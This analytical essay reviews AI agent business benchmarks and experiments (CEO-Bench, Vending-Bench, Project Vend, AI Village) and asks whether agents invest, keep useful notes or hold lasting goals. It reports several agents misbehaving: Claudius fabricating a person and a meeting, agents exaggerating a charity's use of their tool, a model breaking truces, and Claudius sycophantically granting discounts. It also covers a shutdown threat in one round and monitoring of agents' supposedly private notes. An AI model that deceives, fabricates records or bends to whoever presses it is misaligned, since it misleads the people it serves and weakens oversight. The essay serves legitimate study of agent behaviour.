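The program had advantages that the agents lacked. Chen and colleagues picked it as the best of 24 versions, all tested on the same random seed that the agents faced. It also knew which advertising channel worked best for its customers, while the agents had to learn this from sales data. Beating every model is therefore less impressive than it looks, although it shows that steady spending on one group could work. The estimated ceiling of $2.2 billion is an even looser comparison, because it assumes that the company starts all ten research projects on day one. Those projects cost $9.2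 million in total, and the company has only $1 million at that point.

### When training doesn't pay

An agent can invest often and still plan poorly. In the simulated labor market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, agents choose in each of 100 rounds between bidding for work and training. Training closes a tenth of the gap between an agent's current skill and perfect skill, so a skill of 0.5 rises to 0.55, but a skill of 0.9 rises only to 0.91. Training early brings a larger gain and leaves more rounds to use it.

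Eight language models competed with two fixed strategies, and the results are averages over ten runs.

| Agent | Rounds spent training | Total earnings | Average winning bid, as a share of the client's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.9% | $727 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 1.9% | $703 | 74% |
| GLM-4.5 | 5.6% | $649 | 78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.9% | $587 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0% | $494 | 73% |
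| DeepSeek 3.1 | 6.0% | $458 | 79% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.0% | $443 | 76% |
| Specialist (fixed strategy) | 20.8% | $375 | 91% |
| Greedy (fixed strategy) | 11.1% | $284 | 80% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | $212 | 86% |

The two highest earners trained in fewer than 3% of rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained more than any other model and earned about a third less than GPT-OSS-120B. Part of the explanation is that low prices also won jobs. Clients ranked bids by

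reputation^0.6 × (budget / price)^0.4

with some random variation. At their average winning prices, Gemini 2.5 Flash would have needed a reputation about 21% higher than GPT-OSS-120B's to be equally attractive. Their reputations were nearly identical. Agents could also learn while working, so an agent that kept bidding did not necessarily give up all improvement.

But training too little could also be a mistake. Llama 4 Maverick never trained and earned less than both fixed strategies, although it also failed to bid consistently.

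The researchers then changed the rules of the market. With a fixed fee for each job, better work raised an agent's income only through its reputation. When the researchers tied pay to quality, agents trained more over time. When they published the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another and trained less. An agent that weighed the later benefit of training would respond this way, but so might one that only reacted to whatever stood out in its instructions and the latest prices.

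### Building early and using what was learned

*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) adapts the board game Sidereal Confluence. Players trade resources, use converters to turn them into more valuable ones, and bid for colonies and technologies that can produce more in later turns. Only a player's holdings at the end count. An asset that costs 6 units and produces 2 a turn is worth buying with four turns left, when it will return 8, but not with two. A good player therefore buys productive assets early and focuses on scoring later.

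The models ranged from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4. Some games had the same model in every seat, and different models played each other in a 20-game tournament. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview did best in the same-model games, while GPT-4o mini scored much lower.

Feng and colleagues describe planning investments over many turns as a major weakness of agents. In their example, an agent saves resources and keeps its inventory balanced, and each decision looks reasonable. But it buys too few productive assets early and has little capacity to score at the end. This diagnosis comes from reading game records, so it doesn't establish how often agents failed this way.

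One of their other examples is less clear. GPT-4o mini gave up three units of industry, worth 3, for a ship worth 1, and rated this a very good deal. Feng and colleagues treat the trade as a pricing error. But ships are also used to bid on colonies and technologies, so trading extra industry for one could be an investment if it helped the agent win a valuable asset. The result of the next auction would be better evidence than the price of the trade.

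Investment needs good timing as well as a willingness to spend. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ¥100,000 to run up to four online stores for 365 simulated days. In one example, a 40-unit order costs ¥2,447 immediately and brings in no cash until day 16, because the platform holds sales revenue for nine days after shipping.

Eighteen models had five runs each. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged ¥1,431,000 in final assets and Fable 5 averaged ¥805,000, while Qwen3.5-Plus ended with about ¥1,100. The two biggest earners kept the smallest average cash reserves of the 14 models that never went bankrupt. Three models always kept more than ¥15,000 in the bank, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. Fan and colleagues conclude that a large reserve helps an agent survive but limits its growth. Too small a reserve could bankrupt an agent, though. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt on day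 17 in two of its runs, before it had received any revenue, but still averaged ¥702,000.

Each store also had a reputation, and a store with the lowest possible reputation attracted only 15% of the demand of one with the highest, before limits on market size. Shipping orders on time therefore helped later sales, whereas giving refunds in the first Vending-Bench did not. An agent that closed and reopened a store lost that store's reputation. But GPT-5.6 Sol opened nine stores a year on average and still earned the most, and Fan and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of openings and final assets.

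Bargaining can also be an investment, because the agent learns the lowest price a supplier will accept. Each message takes 30 minutes of a 600-minute working day. An agent that learns on its first order that a supplier will accept ¥10 less per item can save ¥400 on every later order of 40 items, but only if it uses that knowledge.

Most agents didn't. Fan and colleagues compared the price of each of 8,647 repeat orders from honest suppliers with the lowest price the agent had already paid that supplier for the same item. By this measure, an agent that pays ¥120, then ¥115, then ¥110 never overpays, while one that pays the same prices in reverse overpays by ¥5 and then by ¥10. They divided each agent's average overpayment by the overpayment that results from shuffling its prices into random order, so a score below 1 means the agent did better than chance.

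Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, at 0.834, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 0.918, scored below 1. The median was 1.369. The benchmark comes mainly from Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model did best on this measure, so an independent repeat would be valuable. GPT-5.6 Sol had high earnings despite learning poorly, with a score of 1.217. An agent with a fast-growing business may reasonably care more about its time than about the last few yuan on an order.

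*EcoGym* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026) tested whether performance carried over between three simulated businesses, each lasting up to 365 days. One was a vending business. In another, the agent worked as a freelancer and could pay for rest to reduce stress, which would otherwise build up and cause burnout. In the third, it ran an online content platform and could take one action a day. It could attract new users, pay creators, tighten moderation, or make the platform more stimulating at the expense of quality.

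The platform's score was its average number of daily users over the year. A user who joined on day 15 and stayed would add about 350 days of use to the total, while one who joined on day 355 would add about ten. Early growth therefore raised the score much more than late growth, and without any action the users would drift away.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on the platform, averaging 1,595 daily users, but earned the least of nine models as a freelancer, at $242. Gemini 3 Pro led the other two businesses, with a net worth of $11,272 in vending and $2,697 in freelance income. *EcoGym* attributes the models' weaknesses to poor strategy in some cases and poor execution in others. The rankings varied across the three businesses, which suggests that handling the rules of each business mattered more than a general willingness to invest, although most of these averages come from only three runs.

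### Higher revenue without growth

In CoffeeBench, another simulated market, agents made circular trades that inflated their reported revenue. If one company sells coffee to another for $1,000 and then buys it back for the same price, each can report $1,000 of revenue. But both have the same money and goods as before, and neither has found a consumer for the coffee.

Fable 5's early spending in CEO-Bench reduced its cash at first but built up the product and customer base that would bring in money later. A circular trade, by contrast, improves the current figure without making the company better able to earn money. If each trade incurs a delivery charge, the company ends up poorer.

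The sales and revenue targets that Seymour Cash set in Project Vend had a similar weakness, because an agent could have met them by selling goods below cost. Progress toward a revenue target is therefore poor evidence that an agent is building a business, even if the target is months away.

### Wholesale supply as a way to control rivals

Two Claude models considered becoming suppliers to their competitors in the Arena. Fable 5 planned to make a rival dependent on it for wholesale goods. Opus 5 offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

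Supplying a rival can be an investment in influence over it. Suppose an agent can buy sodas for $1.00 each because it orders in bulk, while its rival pays $1.35. If the agent sells to the rival at $1.20, it earns 20 cents on each can and the rival saves 15. Both gain immediately, but the agent risks losing sales because the rival can now afford to charge customers less. Taking that risk makes sense if the rival will later agree to higher retail prices for fear of losing its supply.

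The threat is limited by how quickly the rival can find another supplier. A rival that sells 50 cans a day at a profit of 80 cents each loses $160 over four days without stock. The agent's influence ends once a new supplier's goods arrive. It would last longer if the rival had lost track of other suppliers, or if nobody else could offer a similar price.

Fable 5's plan would count as an investment only if the model gave something up for it, for example by charging the rival less than it could have. Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena, so any wholesale business it had didn't earn enough to put it ahead.

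Opus 5's offer looks more like paying for immediate cooperation. If it gave up 10 cents a can on 50 cans a day, the discount would cost $5 a day, and higher retail prices could earn this back the same day. If a rival broke the agreement, Opus 5 could also punish it by withdrawing the discount, without starting a price war. But rivals had good reason not to rely on Opus 5 for stock, since it broke 11 truces in its Arena runs. Opus 5 finished behind GPT-5.6 Sol, so there is little sign that the offer gave it an advantage.

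### Who paid for Project Vend's expansion

Project Vend's new sites and laser etching machine are not good examples of an agent investing, because Anthropic opened the sites for its employees and people added the machine.

An etching machine is a typical growth purchase because the shop pays for it up front and benefits over many sales. If a machine cost $3,000 and saved $15 on each engraved item, the shop would recover the money after 200 items. It would be good evidence of planning if an agent proposed the purchase, estimated future orders and kept enough cash to pay for it. Using a machine somebody else bought is evidence only that the agent can sell engraved items.

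The same caution applies to any profits that followed. More sites and better equipment may have made Claudius and Seymour Cash look like successful investors, although they were mostly running what people had given them.

Claudius also needed a person's approval for its purchases, whereas Luna, the agent running the San Francisco shop, had much more freedom and commissioned a mural. A mural costs money once and may attract passers-by for years, which makes it a better example of an agent choosing to invest than anything in Project Vend's expansion. But Luna may have ordered one because new shops often have murals, without considering how many customers it would bring.

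### Unable to plan or unwilling to invest

An agent may fail to invest because it can't work out which spending will pay off. Alternatively, it may understand the benefit but give it too little weight, or prefer to avoid risk. The simulations provide more evidence about the first problem, since their goals or scoring rules already give agents a reason to consider later periods. An agent that does well in them has shown it can plan for an assigned goal, but it may have no wish to build anything beyond that goal.

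Chen and colleagues also ran a shorter, 50-day version of CEO-Bench and told the agents to maximize their cash over that period. No model they tested finished with more than it started with. An agent that couldn't find a profitable plan in that time should have spent as little as possible. The losses suggest that agents had trouble adjusting their plans or carrying them out, even when their goal was only weeks away.

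Some failures, however, come from not using abilities the model already has. In the labor-market study, agents prompted to consider their own skills, their rivals and their long-term strategy won 1.5 times the market share of agents using the same model with standard prompts. The change in prompts was enough to produce this gain, but some of it may have come from better pricing, so it isn't a direct measure of investment.

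Scaffolding also affected scores in CEO-Bench. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse and took far fewer actions per simulated day inside their developers' coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, than in the researchers' simpler setup. Chen and colleagues suspect this was because the tools' instructions were written for software engineering. A low score in one setup may therefore reflect how much effort the scaffolding encourages.

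Opus 4.7 seems the most likely of the models to be too reluctant to spend. In Vending-Bench 2, where steady trading is enough, it averaged nearly $11,000, while Fable 5 averaged about $5,700. In CEO-Bench, which requires early spending, Fable 5's best run finished with about 180 times as much cash as Opus 4.7's. E-Commerce Bench also suggests that Opus 4.7 spends too little, since it bargained best and lost the smallest share of its spending to fraud but finished eighth in final assets.

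This could still be a problem of ability, because an agent that can't estimate the return on research has good reason to keep its cash. Researchers could test this by telling Opus 4.7 that a particular project will earn back three times its cost by day 200. If it then pays for the project, it probably kept its cash earlier because it couldn't estimate the return. If it believes the figure and still keeps the cash, reluctance is the better explanation.

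## Notes and memory kept for later use

Writing a note is the smallest investment these agents can make. It takes a step or two and no money, so even an agent too cautious to pay for research can do it. Notes also matter more to an agent than to a person, because older text drops out of the agent's context window.

Whether a note is worth writing depends on how hard the information would be to get back. Let w be the cost of writing the note, r the cost of reading it later, L the cost of doing without it, and p the chance that the agent will need the note and find it. On average the note pays for itself when

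p × (L − r) > w

Suppose writing a note and reading it take one message each, and finding a supplier's email address again takes five. The agent should save the address if the chance of needing it again is above one in four. Today's bank balance is never worth saving, because checking it takes one tool call, the same as reading the note.

A note is useful later only if the agent writes it, finds it again when the information matters, and acts on it. An observer can check each of these steps. Sometimes the scaffolding requires the agent to write a note or puts old notes back into the model's context, in which case the foresight belongs at least partly to the developers.

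### Daily summaries that nobody reopened

The first Vending-Bench gave agents three places to save information: a scratchpad for free text, a store that filed each item under a label, and a database searchable by meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the scratchpad every day to write long summaries of what had sold, what was in stock, and whether the day had been good or bad. Backlund and Petersson found that it never retrieved these summaries. Its runs lasted roughly 120 days on average, so writing them took up at least 6% of the 2,000 messages allowed per run.

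By the test, the summaries were not an investment, but they may still have helped. Each one stayed in Sonnet's context window, which took 51 days to fill, so at the same pace the window would always have held about the last seven weeks. When Sonnet ordered Red Bull, it cited average daily sales and weekend peaks, which it could have worked out from recent summaries without opening the scratchpad. Backlund and Petersson also suggest that writing the information out may have helped the model reason, as working through a problem on paper helps people.

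Claude 3.5 Haiku used the scratchpad as heavily as Sonnet but sold an average of 23 items per run, compared with Sonnet's 1,560. The person who played the game used the scratchpad to store suppliers' email addresses and account numbers, which would be needed for every later order.

### The size of the context window

An agent that forgets sooner has more reason to take notes. Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and found no significant difference in how much it used its note tools. So expecting to forget did not seem to be why GPT-4o mini, at least, took notes.

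The agents with larger windows also did worse. Backlund and Petersson take this as a sign that models have trouble picking out what matters in a long input. They also tested whether long inputs explained why agents stopped selling. For each model, they compared the average day its window filled up with the average day its sales stopped.

| Model | Window filled (day) | Sales stopped (day) |
|---|---|---|
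| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing inputs can't be the whole explanation, which seems right, since Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its input had stopped growing. They also suggest that memory limits don't cause the breakdowns at all, but the table is weak evidence for that.

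The low correlation depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Among the other eight, the correlation is about 0.81. Seven of the nine models also stopped selling after their context window had filled, when an agent starts to lose its oldest information. Forgetting would produce this pattern, but so would differences in pace. A model that uses few tokens per simulated day fills its window later and also gets through more days in 2,000 messages, so the day its window fills and the day it stops selling both come later.

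Two other findings count against forgetting as the main cause. GPT-4o mini did no better with a context window twice as large, and the failures that Backlund and Petersson traced usually began with a misreading. The agent had an email giving the delivery date, so a note of the date would not have helped. It assumed the goods had arrived that morning and panicked when they hadn't, although they could still arrive later that day.

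### Supplier notes and endgame plans

Agents in Vending-Bench 2 have more to remember, because some suppliers cheat and others close. An agent can lose the price of an order finding out that a supplier is dishonest, so a record of which suppliers to trust is far more useful than a daily stock count.

Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have kept such a record and used it. *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, by the AI blogger thezvi, quotes Andon Labs calling it the first model they had seen "use memory intelligently", because it went back to its own notes to check which suppliers were good. Andon Labs also credited its high score partly to its good network of suppliers. If the agent ordered from suppliers it had noted as good, those notes pass the whole test and are the clearest case in the vending simulations. The evidence is only a brief description, with no count of how often the agent did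 this.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a lot, but its notes were less useful. Andon Labs found that it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run, or once every three or four simulated days. It also accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, with titles such as biz_state and BUSINESS_STATE, and endgame_plan and ENDGAME_PLAN.

Some notes need frequent rewriting. A status report has to change whenever the stock does, and it may be the only full picture an agent has left after the software compacts its history. But a strategy for a whole year should not need changing twice a week. The paired titles also suggest that the agent sometimes started a new note because it had not found the old one. An agent with two endgame plans may follow the outdated one.

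Opus 4.8 did poorly at its highest reasoning setting, which suggests that the notes did not make up for what it lost in the frequent compactions.

The endgame plans are a sign that the model was thinking about the end of the year. But the system prompt gives the end date and the scoring rule, so the model may not have come up with the idea itself. Andon Labs lists only the plans' titles. Stock levels would not show whether the agent followed a plan to sell everything off, because Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty anyway.

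### Records and rules in Project Vend

Claudius could save information such as current balances and projected cash flow, but Anthropic still listed learning and memory among the substantial challenges of the first phase. Claudius decided to abolish discount codes, a decision worth saving, but soon abandoned it. Either Claudius didn't save the decision or the note made no difference.

One false note from that phase did affect what Claudius did later. On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs, who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting with the team, at which it learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April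 Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to normal work.

So an agent can write a note, use it and still be worse informed than before. The false note may still have helped by giving Claudius a way out of its confusion, but Anthropic does not know why the episode ended.

For the second phase Anthropic added several aids to memory. The table separates what people imposed from what they left to the agent.

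| Aid | Who introduced it | What the agent could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | Anthropic, in phase one | What to save and when to reopen it |
| Customer and supplier records | Anthropic, in phase two | How to use them |
| Reminders | Anthropic, in phase two | Whether to set one, and for when |
| Purchase costs shown with the stock | Anthropic, in phase two | Nothing, since they were always visible |
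| Checks on price and delivery time | Anthropic, in phase two | What to quote after checking |

Reminders would be the best evidence of foresight, because setting one requires the agent to intend something for later, and the software then does the remembering. Anthropic describes the tool but gives no example of Claudius setting a reminder. By contrast, the permanent display of purchase costs meant that Claudius no longer had to remember what a metal cube cost, so a sensible price in the second phase is weak evidence of its memory.

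Anthropic compares the compulsory checks to "a kind of institutional memory", since procedures help employees avoid common mistakes. In the first phase, Claudius tended to quote a low price and an optimistic delivery time immediately. Once Anthropic made it research both before answering, its prices rose and its promised waits grew longer, but they were more realistic. The comparison is fair as a description of the shop, but Anthropic's staff made the investment by noticing the mistake, working out a remedy and making it a permanent rule for Claudius to follow.

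When the agents wrote freely, the results were often useless. Claudius and its chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, sometimes chatted all night. One message celebrating a conversation of 12 hours and 47 minutes listed "27 notes chronicling ultimate journey" and an "infinite pipeline" among the night's achievements, though the number of notes may not be real.

Andon Labs saw similar behavior at its own machines. A chief executive agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 became alarmed because staff were slow to handle refunds, and it produced many "practically meaningless" notes and tasks, including a task numbered 442. The number of notes is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent invests in the future.

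The agents at those machines also received a scheduled daily message asking them to reflect on their goals and actions, so any daily reflection was a response to a prompt. They could also write private notes. Andon Labs told the agents that nobody else could see these notes, but monitored them to learn the agents' goals. An agent with plans of its own might well record them there, unless it suspected that someone was reading. Andon Labs reported that its agents' efforts to gain power never went beyond what growing a business would require.

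### How the AI Village stores memories

In the AI Village, the software makes agents write notes, according to the organisers' description in AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026). After up to about 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to add to its memory file and starts a new session. If the file has grown past its maximum length, the agent must shorten it. The prompt for the next session includes the updated file.

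So a Village agent's memory file is not evidence of investment by itself. Even its length depends partly on the rules, because the software rejects a rewritten file of fewer than 7,500 characters, as Gemini 3.1 Pro found by experiment. In a file from 29 May 2026 that AI Digest published, a temporary agent reminded itself of this minimum, then listed all 41 tests for a software project it had already marked as complete.

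The same file contains a warning that could be useful in any later task. The agent had opened the Village's public website, which was showing a live feed of the agent's own screen. It mistook this for the screen of another agent that was stuck and clicked to help, which changed its own screen. It also asked in the chat whether someone could check on the stuck agent. Afterwards it saved an instruction never to open the site again.

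Condensing a memory can also remove the doubts attached to it. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes this happening when the agents were trying to reduce global poverty. They had built a tool for checking eligibility for benefits, and the charity Heifer International sent them a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents treated the reply as proof that the tool was useful and saved it as something to mention in all future outreach. As Claudius did with its imaginary meeting, they acted on a false note, and by the end they were telling people that the charity was using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

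Agents also keep records outside the memory file, in online documents and code repositories, which they aren't required to read. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, found that they rarely read them. They write guides for new agents without telling them where to look, and they record lessons and then learn them again. She compares this with TerraLingua, a study of agents in a simulated world, where documents left by earlier agents helped later ones only if the later ones read and reused them.

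### What lasted after a change of goal

The agents keep their memory files when the organisers set a new goal. Even agents that have left can return with their memories intact, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* The setup still pushes agents toward the new goal. AI Digest's *How the AI Village works* explains that the system prompt reminds them of the current goal, and in some announcements the organisers suggest that agents write in their memories that the old goal is over.

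Mistaken beliefs persisted. While the agents were competing to sell merchandise, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly misclicked and recorded the results as software errors. Tekofsky thinks this led it to expect another bug the next time it misclicked. She also asks whether a fresh copy of the model would have developed the same habit, but the Village runs only one copy of each model, so this can't be tested there.

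Other agents shared the belief. During a free week in August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set out to document the Village's "platform instabilities". AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* reports that the agents spent most of that week describing bugs that were probably their own mistakes. They were still blaming the platform in October, according to AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025), and again in December, until one of the organisers reminded them that most of the problems were user error. These accounts are summaries of the agents' work, and at least some were written by a language model and may contain inaccuracies.

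The agents sometimes corrected what they remembered. In February 2026, when they could again choose their own goals, they discovered that any of them could publish a website through the code-hosting service GitHub. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)* calls their earlier belief to the contrary a year-long misconception. In the same week, they expanded a log of the Village's history from 276 events to 487 and turned it into an interactive timeline (AI Digest, *Pick your own goal*, 2026). Nobody had assigned them the timeline. It would count as an investment if a later project used it, but that is doubtful because Kozobarich observed that agents build histories no one reads.

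A useful lesson survived at least one change of goal. On 25 May 2026 the organisers asked the agents to spend the day improving their memories. Claude Opus 4.7 had twice sent other agents the same feedback, although its memory file contained a rule to check for duplicates first. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves" and that it had to turn them into steps carried out at fixed points. GPT-5.5 agreed and wrote a script that made it fill in a short form before sending a message. Anthropic had solved a similar problem for Claudius by imposing checks, whereas these agents designed their own, though only after the organisers asked them to work on memory.

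Four days later the agents were building coordination tools that the temporary agent had proposed. According to that agent's memory file, both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contributed code for detecting duplicate messages. They had apparently applied Monday's lesson to Friday's work, and doing so passes the whole test. It required little foresight, however, because the software had put their memories in every prompt and duplicate messages were still a nuisance.

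OpenAI's o3 is the best candidate for an agent that returned to earlier work on its own. During a free week in October 2025, the agents' projects included bots that used material from NASA. The following week, each agent was supposed to build a personal website, but AI Digest reports that o3 spent part of the time debugging its bot for NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day, making dozens of attempts.

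Distraction may explain o3's return to the bot more simply than attachment to the project does. Tekofsky reports that o3 regularly abandoned assigned goals to work on spreadsheets. A failed run of the bot, or a line about unfinished work in o3's memory file, could also have prompted it to resume. Calling the return unprompted would require checking that o3's prompts from that week didn't mention the bot before o3 went back to work on it.

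## Assigned horizons, reactions to context and lasting goals

OpenAI's o3 would have made the same repairs to its astronomy bot whether it cared about the project or had just come across a line about unfinished work. To show that agents like it have lasting goals, someone would have to establish three claims:

1. Agents accepted costs now in return for larger gains later.
2. They accepted those costs because of the later gains.
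3. They would go on caring about later periods if their instructions changed.

The record supports the claim about costs, mostly for recent models in simulations. In its best run of CEO-Bench, for example, Claude Fable 5 spent more than a third of its company's starting cash within 30 days, and the business earned that back many times over. Some older cases only look similar. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's second-shortest run of the first Vending-Bench, the agent blamed poor sales on the machine's location. Backlund and Petersson report that it looked up permits for a new spot, tried to get a tax number and set up meetings with vendors about other sites. Sales were actually poor because it had not worked out how to stock the machine it had, so a second one would have stood empty too.

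The claim about reasons holds in a few cases. Fable 5 wrote a program late in that CEO-Bench run to forecast its cash, so it was evidently taking its later cash into account. Other remarks are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 explained an unpaid refund by saying "every dollar counts", which thezvi quotes from Andon Labs' account. An agent could say that because it was planning for the end of the year or because it avoids paying out money whenever it can.

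Only the claim about changed instructions distinguishes a lasting goal from an assigned horizon. An agent might plan carefully for 365 days because Andon Labs told it to, but have no goal for the shop after that.

### What the instructions asked for

Andon Labs tells each agent in Vending-Bench 2 that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance at the end of one year". The two preceding sentences also mention the year, and the software resends all three to the model at every step, well over a thousand times in a run. thezvi quotes another line of the prompt, which gives the agent "full agency" and tells it to "do what it takes to maximize profits". Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives a blunter version, "Do whatever it takes" to maximize the balance "after one year of operation". The versions differ in how much misconduct an agent might think they permit, but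 they have the same end date.

An agent that follows these instructions has good reason to restock in March, look for cheap suppliers early, and buy nothing that pays off only after day 365. Its patience during the year is evidence that it can plan, but little evidence of whether the model would care about the shop if the instructions hadn't mentioned a year.

The instructions in the other experiments set different horizons.

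| Setup | What the agent should achieve | End date in its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | The highest possible bank balance | One year |
| Arena round with Claude Mythos Preview | More profit than its rivals | One year, with shutdown for less profitable agents |
| Project Vend, phase one | Profits, without the balance falling below $0 | None in the published part |
| Project Vend, phase two | Profits, plus the chief executive agent's targets | The end of a day, week or quarter |
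| AI Village | The organisers' current goal | Usually one to four weeks away |

The source for the shutdown threat is *Andon Labs*, a web page describing the company's tests of Claude models. The threat gives the agent a stake in what happens after the year ends. But an agent that tried to survive past day 365 would be responding to the prompt, so this would not be evidence of a lasting goal. The threat also rewards beating rivals over earning money. This gave agents in that round a reason to break truces, which agents scored only on their own balances would not have.

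Project Vend's first phase is more informative because Anthropic's published instructions set no end date. An agent that took them literally would treat the shop as permanent, and would have more reason than any agent in Vending-Bench to protect its prices and reputation. If Claude Sonnet 3.7 had its own concern for later periods, an open-ended job should have brought it out, but Claudius showed little sign of it. This is only modest evidence against a lasting goal, because the model also failed at tasks that needed no foresight, such as looking up what a metal cube cost before selling it.

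In the second phase, the chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, supplied the missing dates. In one message quoted by Anthropic, Cash praised a day's revenue of $408.75 as 208% of target, which implies a daily target of about $197. It then reported $2,649.20 earned toward a quarterly target of $15,000. Cash put the remaining gap at $12,287.25, but it was $12,350.80. From then on, any date Claudius worked toward may have come from Cash.

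The AI Village comes closest to testing whether agents still care about a goal after they are no longer told to pursue it, because it changes the goal itself. Its agents kept their mistaken belief that a platform was buggy through several changes of goal, but apart from o3's bot, there is little sign that they kept pursuing an old project. However, every prompt restates the current goal, so an agent still attached to earlier work would be under constant pressure to drop it.

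### Claudius and the people who asked

Claudius offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. At that rate, a shop loses money on anything that costs it more than three quarters of the listed price. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius began its reply with "You make an excellent point!" and, after more discussion, announced a plan to simplify its prices. It abolished the discount but brought it back within days.

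An assigned horizon doesn't explain the reversal, since Anthropic reports no change of date or instructions between the two decisions. A lasting concern for profit should have led Claudius to keep the new policy, or at least to argue when customers asked for exceptions. The simplest explanation is that each decision followed the latest conversation. Claudius dropped the discounts while an employee was arguing against them, and it had repeatedly given codes to employees who pressed for them over Slack. It may also have forgotten its decision, which would have had much the same effect, because a policy missing from the context can't affect the next reply.

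Claudius did not always act on the latest message, however. It gave way most readily when somebody wanted something from it. When a customer pointed out that Claudius was selling Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, it changed nothing.

The pattern continued in the second phase. Anthropic reports that the manager, Seymour Cash, refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to let customers pay less or get money back. Cash approved about eight requests for each refusal, so Claudius must have asked some 900 times. A shopkeeper focused on a quarterly target would have had little reason to ask so often.

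Employees even changed Claudius's idea of who ran the business. During the vote on a name for the chief executive agent, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed that their entire part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. The colleague then proposed "Big Mihir" instead, and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to take back control.

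A report of shoplifting had a similar effect. Claudius offered the employee who reported it a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Security can be a sensible investment for a shop that loses a lot of stock, but Claudius had not estimated its losses. It backed down as soon as another employee said Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

Anthropic then handed the agent to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, because its own employees had grown used to the shop and were trying fewer tricks. The reporters tested the setups from both phases and found creative ways to get goods for free. Futurism contrasts such failures with the roughly $8,000 that Opus 4.6 earned in Vending-Bench 2 and describes a major improvement. The model had improved, but its customers were also different. Many people in the newsroom tried to talk the agent out of its stock,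 while simulated customers buy from the machine or email to ask for a refund, so the $8,000 doesn't show how Opus 4.6 would have handled the reporters.

The employees' boredom also makes Project Vend's apparent recovery harder to interpret. Anthropic says better prompts reduced the unwise discounts, but adds that it helped that colleagues had begun to tire of asking for deals. If Claudius had mainly been reacting to requests, its margins would have improved once the requests slowed, even if it planned no better than before.

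### Idle agents and a dead business

In the first Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson's software sent a fixed reminder whenever the model replied without using a tool: "Continue on your mission by using your tools." An agent therefore could not end its run by stopping work. Some of the persistence in these long runs came from this repeated instruction to continue the task.

Average tool use fell for all the models as the simulation went on, with a marked drop after about day 120. This average exaggerates how much individual agents slowed down. Backlund and Petersson attribute most of the decline for the two best models to fewer runs still going at later dates. But o3-mini's net worth did fall during one of its idle stretches, around day 150.

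The late inactivity does not look like a sensible winding down before the end, since every extra sale at a profit raised the score until the last message. The stopping points also varied too much to reflect a common deadline. Sonnet made its last sale 82% of the way through its run on average, and Claude 3.5 Haiku 13% of the way through. GPT-4o mini idled even when there was no daily fee.

The breakdowns show more clearly what the agents were reacting to. In the run in which it emailed the FBI, Sonnet had misjudged a delivery and misremembered the rules. It believed it would fail after ten days without sales, but the actual condition was ten straight days of unpaid fees. Working to this false deadline, it searched for an emergency contact, wrote to an executive team it had imagined, and announced that less than 24 hours remained before "critical failure conditions".

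The agent then closed the business with $476 in the bank. That would have paid the fee for another 238 days, and the goods might have been in the storeroom the next time it looked. When the software reminded it to continue, it answered that "The business is dead" and that "No mission can continue". Its replies to later reminders were stranger, including a notice that the business was "metaphysically impossible", and the last reply was empty.

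Sonnet's lowest final net worth across its five runs was also $476, so the balance probably did not change after that point. The simulated clock advanced only when Sonnet made tool calls, and it made none for several hundred messages. Checking the storeroom once more would have taken one message, and even a slight interest in what the business could still earn would have been a reason to do it.

Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from a similar collapse. At message 245 it declared that its business had failed. More than 700 messages later it was still answering the reminders, begging for something to do and offering to search for cat videos or write a screenplay about a sentient vending machine. It then started to narrate its own actions as a story in which the agent opened its inbox without much hope. While doing so, Gemini noticed the date on a delivery email it had seen before. The email had arrived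 after its failed attempt to stock the machine, so the goods were there after all. It had them put into the machine and made some sales.

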